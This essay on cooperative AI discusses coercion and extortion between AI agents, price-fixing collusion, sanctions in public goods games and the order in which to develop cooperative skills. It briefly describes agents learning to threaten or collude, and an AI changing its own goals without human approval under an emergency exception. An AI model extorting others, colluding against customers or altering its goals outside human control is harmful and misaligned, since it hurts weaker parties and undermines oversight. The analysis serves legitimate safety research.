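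The system requires a private moment for the voter and a way to submit votes anonymously. An agent has neither if the coercer runs the computer it uses or can read its logs. In a small group, the result can also reveal individual votes. If all five members vote in favour, everyone knows how each one voted. The system also can't hide whether a target has handed over money or data.

Hidden votes also conflict with some of the other safeguards. Surrogate goals and programs that renegotiate work best when agents can inspect one another, and public records of behaviour help protect outsiders from favouritism. A sensible compromise would be to open an agent's general bargaining policy to inspection but keep its individual votes secret.

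### Making it easier to leave

A target that can leave, or recover from the harm, has less to fear. If backups cut the firm's loss from deleted records from 100 to 15, the firm will never pay more than 15. If the agent can demand only 15 and still loses 20 whenever it carries out a threat, it needs more than 57% of its targets to pay in order to profit, up from 40%.

Backups reduce the harm a threatener can do, so unlike a refusal policy, they help even if the threatener has already committed to the threat or thinks the firm is bluffing. They also don't require anyone to decide whether a demand is fair. An agent that depends on a marketplace is similarly protected if it can sell elsewhere and take its customer list and record of good behaviour with it. Regulators could require marketplaces to allow this.

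Leaving doesn't protect a target from harm that follows them. A volunteer programmer can stop maintaining a project, but a hostile post about them will still be online.

Easy exit can also weaken cooperation. In the repeated game between the two delivery firms, sharing was worthwhile if a firm valued each round at least half as much as the one before. If a cheat could leave and earn 2 per round with someone new, instead of 1 by staying, that fraction would have to be at least two thirds. A record of past behaviour that moves with the agent helps because it makes leaving easier for honest agents than for cheats.

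### Training agents not to threaten

Developers can also train agents not to coerce others. Some recent models already refuse most instructions to coerce, so training can evidently reduce threats. However, it is difficult to define what to ban. A ban on threats would not cover an agent that insists on its own terms, which may get as much from a weak partner, and a ban on mentioning penalties would stop an agent from warning a customer about a late fee. It would be better to train agents not to create a harm to gain leverage, while letting them state lawful consequences that the principal has authorised.

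A developer that trains its agents not to make threats can put its own customers at a disadvantage and help its competitors' customers. In the example of dividing 10, A gives up 1.5 by not making its threat and B gives up 0.5, whether or not the other side makes one. This disadvantage is a good reason for laws or industry standards that apply to all developers, although customers may also avoid agents with a reputation for extortion.

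The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test for the related fault of recommending an irreversible commitment without considering safer options. The tests would start with simple conversations, then move to realistic negotiations between agents. The Center also recognises that broad training against commitments might do harm by delaying those that would prevent a conflict.

Surrogate goals can also conflict with rules meant to keep AI systems under control. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that a rule forbidding an AI system to change its values without human approval could prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency, when no human is available. It suggests that developers might allow an exception for that case. But such an exception could be very dangerous if the system misjudges the situation or looks for an excuse to change its goals. Developers could avoid the problem by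 choosing and testing any surrogate goal before they deploy the system.

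## Whether cooperative skill can be spread without its harms

Agents that never threatened one another would be safe to deal with, but a group of them might be unable to stop a member from benefiting from the others' contributions without contributing. Economists study this problem with the public goods game, in which group members can pay towards something that benefits everyone in the group, including those who pay nothing.

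### Fines and expulsion

Suppose four agents have 20 tokens each and can put as many as they like into a common pool. The pool grows by 60% and the four share it equally, so each token contributed returns 0.4 to every agent. If all of them contribute everything, the pool grows from 80 to 128 and each gets 32. If one agent keeps its 20 tokens, the pool grows from 60 to 96 and each gets 24, so the free rider ends with 44. An agent loses 0.6 on every token it contributes, whatever the others do, so four self-interested agents contribute nothing and end with 20 each.

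An agent gains 12 more tokens by free riding than by contributing, so any fine above 12 would remove the temptation. Imposing a fine usually costs something, though. If each of the three contributors spends 2 tokens on punishment, and each token spent takes 3 from the free rider, the free rider loses 18. The contributors could instead expel the free rider before sharing the pool, leaving it with only its own 20 tokens.

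| | Free rider | Each contributor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes | – | 32 | 128 |
| One agent free rides and nobody responds | 44 | 24 | 116 |
| The contributors fine it | 26 | 22 | 92 |
| The contributors expel it | 20 | 32 | 116 |

Fining and expulsion both leave the free rider with less than the 32 tokens it could have had by contributing. The fine destroys 24 tokens, while expulsion only moves the free rider's share to the others, so contributors lose by fining and gain by expelling. This gain depends on what the pool funds. A shared map is as useful to four agents as to three, so if the pool funds one, contributors get nothing extra by expelling anyone. If the pool funds cleaner air, they can't keep the free rider out at all.

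The group also has to notice the free riding. An agent that free rides unnoticed gets 44, so the threat of expulsion deters it only if the group catches it more than half the time, and the fine of 18 does so only if the group catches it more than two-thirds of the time.

### Paying to punish

A self-interested contributor would not pay to fine others in the last round, because there is no later behaviour to influence. In earlier rounds it would prefer to let others pay for the fines, which economists call second-order free riding. If everyone reasons this way, nobody expects to be fined, so nobody contributes.

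People don't behave like this. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had 112 students play the game above for money, ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some students stayed in the same group of four, and others joined a new group every round. In the rounds with punishment, a student could pay to cut another's earnings for that round by 10% or more, and the price rose steeply with the size of the cut.

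| Average contribution, out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment | Last round without | Last round with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New groups every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Students in changing groups punished free riders even though they gained nothing by it, since they would almost never meet the same free rider again. In the groups that stayed together, a student who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average lost about two-thirds of that round's earnings to punishment. Contributions jumped in the first round that allowed punishment, which suggests that students expected it and adjusted before anyone punished them.

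In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2003), the same two economists found evidence that people punish because free riding makes them angry. An AI agent that simply maximises its principal's payoff has no such motive. Clifton notes that AI systems also lack evolved signals of intention, such as visible anger, so the agent may struggle to convince others that it would punish. A developer could train agents to punish free riders even at a loss, but a willingness to do harm at a loss also makes an extortioner's threats credible.

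### Punishing those who contribute

Participants in these experiments can punish anyone, not only free riders. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, using the same fine, in which spending 1 token takes 3 from the person punished. In every city, some students punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. In some cities, they punished these people as harshly as they punished free riders.

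| Average contribution, out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Average contributions were lower in cities where students punished contributors more often.

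Higher contributions don't guarantee that a group is better off, because punishment costs tokens. In Boston, the rise of 8.7 tokens was worth about 5.2 tokens per person per round. Each token spent on punishment destroys 4 in total, so the group would lose its whole gain if members spent more than 1.3 tokens each per round. In Muscat and Athens, punishment didn't increase cooperation, so the tokens students spent on it were wasted.

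Revenge probably explains some of the punishment of contributors. Students who had just been punished were more inclined to punish people who had given at least as much as they had. They couldn't see who had punished them, but high contributors were the most likely suspects. Students also punished contributors more harshly in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging.

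These comparisons between countries are only correlations. In experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* varied how many people cooperated and found that more cooperation led to more punishment of cooperators. Low cooperation may therefore be linked to punishment of cooperators because the punishment reduces cooperation, not because low cooperation causes the punishment.

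People punish contributors more when punishment is unreliable. In *The cost of noise*, the effect of a punishment was partly random. People punished more, but much of the increase fell on contributors, and cooperation didn't improve. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015) tested punishment in southern Europe, where earlier research had found that people often punished contributors. Punishing contributors undermined cooperation in the standard game, but sanctions worked well in a game where the smallest contribution determined what everyone got. Agents that each supply an essential part of a service are in a situation closer to the second game.

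### Why expulsion may outlast fines

Evolutionary models let researchers compare fines with expulsion when nobody punishes for its own sake. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2012) models a large population in which players copy strategies that earn more. The main difference between fines and expulsion appears when almost everyone is a free rider.

With the numbers used above, one contributor among three free riders puts in 20 tokens and gets back 8. If the contributor also pays to fine the others, it ends with even less, so fining can't spread from a small start. A contributor that expels the other three keeps the whole pool of 32, minus the cost of expelling them. If each expulsion costs less than 4 tokens, the contributor ends with more than the 20 that free riders usually get.

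Expulsion also reduces the problem of second-order free riding, in which contributors leave the expelling to others. Within any one group, these contributors do better than those that expel. But they sometimes end up in groups where nobody expels, and free riders then exploit them. This never happens to agents that expel, so they can earn more on average as long as a few free riders remain.

*Competitions between prosocial exclusions and punishments in finite populations* (Liu, Chen and Szolnoki, 2017) models direct competition between expelling free riders and fining them. Players could contribute, free ride, stay out of the game, or contribute and also sanction free riders. Those who sanctioned could either fine or expel, and either pay for each case or pay a fixed sum in advance to maintain a standing institution. In a large population whose members reliably copied more successful players,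 those who expelled case by case made up about 57% of the population over time, and those who fined case by case made up about 43%. Almost no one used any other strategy.

The result changed when players could also sanction contributors who did not share the cost of sanctioning. Players who paid in advance for a standing system of expulsion then took over completely. Their strategy was the most exclusionary one available, and it solved the free-rider problem by expelling everyone who did not fund the system, including honest contributors and players who sanctioned free riders by other means.

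Both models make assumptions that favor expulsion. Sasaki and Uchida point out that theirs assumes players can detect free riders with little or no loss of payoff. If detection lowers payoffs too much, contributors that skip it do better, and cooperation breaks down. Neither model includes honest agents blacklisted by mistake, and in both, expulsion affects an agent only through one round's payoff, while real expulsion may last much longer and do far more damage.

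### An AI planner that kept defectors connected

Groups may need less punishment if someone can arrange who deals with whom. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, placed simple bots in networks of people playing a public goods game. When the bots intervened in people's choice of partners, cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4%.

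McKee and colleagues trained their AI planner for a similar task. Sixteen people, linked in a network, played 15 rounds. Each round, a player could cooperate by paying 5 cents per neighbour to give each of them 10 cents. The planner received everyone's last choice and recommended links to make or break, which the players could accept or reject. It had learned its strategy in simulations with bots that imitated how people had played earlier games.

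| Who recommended new links | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 42.8% |
| A program that chose at random | 57.0% |
| A program that separated defectors from cooperators | 61.2% |
| The AI planner | 77.7% |

Cooperation started at about 69.5% on average and rose only under the AI planner. The program that separated defectors, which used a strategy based on Shirado and Christakis's work, only slowed the decline. The two experiments differed in other ways, so this result doesn't show that the bots' success was due to chance.

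To move defectors into small cooperative neighbourhoods, the planner almost always recommended breaking links between two defectors and linking cooperators to one another. Early in the game, it often suggested new links between defectors and cooperators, but later it more often recommended cutting them to protect the cooperators. In a simplified version that McKee and colleagues wrote by hand, the chance of recommending such a cut rose from 4.8% in the first round to 72.2% in the last.

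The treatment was mild but still limited how much defectors could earn. A defector with three cooperating neighbours gets 30 cents a round, whereas one with eight would get 80. A cooperator with eight neighbours, six of whom cooperate, receives 60 cents and pays 40, leaving 20, which is still less than the defector with three earns. Throughout the experiment, defectors also earned on average at least as much as cooperators. Money therefore doesn't fully explain why people switched to cooperating, and McKee and colleagues suggest that a sense of fairness or a wish to conform played a part.

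This is the main obstacle to using the same approach with AI agents. An agent that only maximised its payoff would have little reason to stop defecting. Language-model agents might respond more like people, since those in Chen's experiments copied their group's behaviour, but this would need to be tested.

However, a group could publish the handwritten version's rule and let members check that the planner follows it. This version uses only the round number and players' latest choices, and it worked about as well as the neural network in a test with another 224 people. How the planner treated defectors also mattered. Cooperation fell when a planner created a similar number of links but ignored how people had behaved, and it fell sharply when a planner tried to connect everybody.

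Researchers are looking for similarly simple rules in other games. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) trained a planner to divide a shared resource among simulated players, then reduced its strategy to rules based on how much of the resource remained and how many connections a player had.

### When a sanction is legitimate

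Fines and expulsion are coercive in the sense used earlier, but whether they are legitimate can't depend on the penalty alone. Suppose three members tell a fourth, which has always contributed fully, that they will expel it unless it hands over 11 tokens every round. It gets 32 tokens a round inside the group and would have 20 outside, so it complies and keeps 21. The same threat deterred the free rider, but here it is extortion because the demand benefits only the three. A rule that everyone contributes 20, by contrast, leaves every member better off.

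A sanction should therefore enforce a rule that also binds the enforcers and that members know before they act. A contract meets this test when each party knowingly accepts a penalty for breach. Consent is weaker evidence if an agent had no alternative when it signed.

The penalty should also be no larger than needed to deter free riders. If the group always catches them, a fine of 13 deters them as well as a fine of 40 and harms a wrongly accused agent much less. The accused agent needs to see the evidence and have a way to appeal, and the penalty should end once the agent has made up for the breach.

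Enforcers should not profit from finding someone guilty. If all four agents have contributed and the pool has grown to 128 tokens, three of them can expel the fourth and get almost 43 each instead of 32. Expulsion spreads in the evolutionary models because it benefits those who carry it out, but the same benefit gives real members a motive to invent an offence. The motive disappears if an expelled contributor takes its 32 tokens with it, because the others then get 32 each whether or not they expel it.

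Herrmann and colleagues think their results help explain why modern societies discourage revenge and leave punishment to central institutions. They also found that informal sanctions seem to work better where people trust the law, so informal sanctions and the law may strengthen each other. For AI agents, this is a reason to prefer a common procedure for punishment over letting each agent punish whomever it likes. The procedure also needs limits, because whoever controls it could use it to extort every member at once.

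### The case for spreading cooperative skill

If groups often need to punish and exclude to cooperate, agents that become better at cooperating may also become better at punishing and excluding. Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless hypothesise that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill "tend to be, on net, broadly welfare improving". They argue that the direct benefits of cooperation will often outweigh the harm to outsiders, that gains in coercive skill will largely cancel out, and that history has favoured larger and more inclusive forms of cooperation.

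The argument about direct benefits is that cooperation, by definition, makes those who cooperate better off, while harm to outsiders is only a possible side effect. If everyone becomes more skilled at cooperating, most people will belong to some groups that benefit, even if other groups leave them out.

But a side effect can be larger than the benefit. Suppose a product costs 2 to make, and one customer would pay up to 10 for it and another up to 5. Competing sellers charge 2, so the customers gain 8 and 3. If the sellers agree to charge 10, only the first customer buys. The sellers gain 8 and the customers lose 11, so greater skill at reaching and keeping such agreements would lower the total.

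It also matters who shares the skill, because spreading it evenly among sellers doesn't help customers who have none. Patience isn't exactly a skill, but it allowed the sellers in Keppo and colleagues' pricing simulations to cooperate with each other, and customers did worse when both sellers were patient.

Customers might benefit if they had capable agents too. Each customer usually loses too little from a high price to spend time organising against it, but agents could pool orders or compare prices for thousands of people at little cost. This may be the best reason to expect broad gains in skill to help outsiders, because it would let many of them form groups of their own. Customers would need to be able to afford agents about as good as the sellers' agents, and the sellers would have to deal with the customers' agents.

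Even equal access to skill would not end exclusion. In Hughes and colleagues' chip game, giving all three agents contracts still left one of them out, because the prize was fixed and better cooperation could only change who got it. The hypothesis is more plausible where cooperation creates something new, as when firms pool traffic data, than where it mainly decides who gets an existing prize. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that the argument depends on the social context and the kind of skill, but they do not specify when it holds.

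### Whether gains in coercion cancel out

Dafoe and colleagues compare coercive skill to skill at chess. If both players train, neither gains much of an advantage, whereas two agents that both become better at cooperating can create more together. They think the chess comparison fits best when coercion only moves wealth from one party to another. They expect gains in destructive power to often cancel out too, because each side deters the other, as with nuclear weapons.

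The experiments on learned extortion partly support this argument. Coercive skills did cancel out, but only between agents of similar ability. Even if every developer released better agents, people with older agents or none could become easier to exploit.

Destructive threats make failed talks more damaging, even when the two sides are evenly matched. In the earlier example of dividing 10, mutual threats changed the split only slightly, but failed talks then left the two sides with a combined total of −10 instead of 0. If talks fail 5% of the time, the expected total is 9 with threats and 9.5 without. Threats might deter conflict, but because they make failure 20 worse than agreement instead of 10, they would have to at least halve the chance of failure to make up for the added damage.

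The nuclear example is weak evidence that it does. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that is a single run of about 80 years. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, there would still have been a 45% chance of avoiding one over that period. Over a century, the same annual risk would make at least one nuclear war more likely than not. The record is therefore consistent with successful deterrence, but also with a dangerous level of risk and good luck.

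Clifton raises a related concern that research on commitment might make threats more common and more effective. Such research could also do a great deal of good, since laws that make contracts credible seem to have allowed large gains from trade. He adds that people can do harm by applying idealised theories of rational choice too naively, which some critics say happened in Cold War strategy.

### The historical argument

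Dafoe and colleagues suggest that larger cooperative structures seem to have been more effective than smaller parasitic or rival ones, and that better cooperation will therefore tend to favour arrangements that include more people. Their historical argument begins with single cells, which gave rise to organisms, some of which formed colonies and societies. Among people, tribes gave way to cities, states and global trade.

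One objection is survivorship bias, the error of judging something only by the examples that lasted. Suppose people form ten leagues of equal size. Four last, and each of their members gains 5. Six collapse, and each of their members loses 4. On average, people lose 0.4 by joining a league. Someone who later studies only the surviving leagues will conclude that joining one always benefits people. The people a successful league conquered or drove out may also have left fewer records than its members.

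Survival is also a poor measure of welfare. A state can outlast its neighbours because it taxes and conscripts more effectively, even if its subjects would have been happier in a smaller one. Many states grew by conquest, so their size is partly evidence of successful coercion. Dafoe and colleagues think competition between groups plausibly drove the major advances in cooperation. If so, a full account of their benefits would have to subtract what the losing groups suffered.

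A larger group isn't always more inclusive either. An empire may contain millions of people who have no say in how it divides its gains. Like shop C when it joined late, they may be worse off as members than if nobody had cooperated.

History gives good evidence that cooperation on a very large scale is possible and can last. It is less useful for predicting how AI agents will affect outsiders, because people usually had years or generations to respond to new kinds of cooperation with new laws, as they did when competition law followed cartels. Developers can now give a new negotiating skill to millions of agents in a single update, which leaves much less time to find out whom it harms.

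Each of the three arguments is therefore more convincing if gains in skill reach outsiders and weaker parties at about the same time as everyone else. The hypothesis depends heavily on this condition, which is implied by the word "broadly", and it may not hold when people pay for their agents.

### Which skills to develop first

Developers might make harm less likely by advancing some cooperative skills before others. This applies differential technology development, the idea that the order in which technologies arrive can matter as much as whether they arrive. *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's course on the field, gives the example that fewer people would have died if seat belts had been common before cars became fast.

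Dafoe and colleagues suggest several candidates for early development. One is cheap talk, meaning messages that take no resources to send and bind nobody. An agent can ignore messages that don't help it, so in theory cheap talk should rarely do harm. Other candidates are trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that can prove what an agent observed. They also ask whether joint commitments favour cooperation more than commitments by a single party.

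Joint commitments normally bind only those who agree to them, so teaching agents to make them is a promising way to spread cooperative skill while limiting coercion. It does little to prevent exclusion, though, because price-fixing agreements are joint commitments too. Other cooperative skills also have both helpful and harmful uses.

| Skill | Use in cooperation | Use in coercion | Use in exclusion |
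|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting what others will accept | Finding a deal that suits both sides | Finding the largest demand a target will meet | Finding partners who will take the smallest share |
| Verifying what others did | Catching free riders | Checking whether a target obeyed | Catching cartel members that cut prices |
| Committing alone | Making promises credible | Making threats credible | Making a refusal to deal credible |
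| Committing jointly | Making contracts binding | Locking in terms that a target signed under threat | Keeping a cartel or closed pool together |
| Punishing | Deterring free riders | Extortion | Driving out honest contributors |

Cheap talk can also cause harm, as in the earlier experiments on majority voting, where private messages helped proposers keep more for themselves. An agent can safely ignore a channel only if it can tell that the messages are harming it.

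The Cooperative AI Foundation concludes that essentially every ability to influence others has both safe and dangerous uses. It is especially concerned that an AI system with harmful goals would be much more dangerous if it were good at influencing others. It also sees no clear technical line between cooperation and collusion. A test that measured only how well agents work together would give both a high score.

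A better test would measure three effects of each new skill: how much more the members gain, how weaker partners fare, and what happens to outsiders. Suppose one skill raises members' gains by 10 and harms others by 2, while another raises gains by 15 and harms others by 9. The first does more good overall (8 against 6), but researchers who measured only members' gains would choose the second. The results would apply only to the situations tested, because a skill that does little harm among equals might do a lot when one side is much stronger.

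The harm from one skill can also depend on which other skills agents already have. Punishment works poorly when its effects are unreliable, and expulsion works in the models because free riders are easy to detect. This is a reason to develop ways of establishing what an agent did, and of appealing against mistakes, before giving agents more power to punish. Similarly, it would be safer to make it easy for agents to leave a marketplace before making its rules easier to enforce. But verification also helps a coercer check whether a target has obeyed, so developing it first still carries some risk.

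Developers may be unable to choose the order in which a model gains skills. Training that makes a language model better at predicting people probably makes it better at negotiating, persuading and threatening at the same time. Developers have more control over what surrounds the model, such as the contracts it can sign, the records it can see and the penalties it can impose. For example, they could let agents sign joint contracts but give them no way to bind themselves to carrying out a threat.

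Even there, it is hard to know in advance which precautions will matter. The Foundation notes that people might not have seen the importance of seat belts before the first car accidents. It says the field has no clear answer yet about what to develop first. It advises researchers to consult colleagues who work on safety before publishing anything that might increase the risks, because publication often can't be undone.
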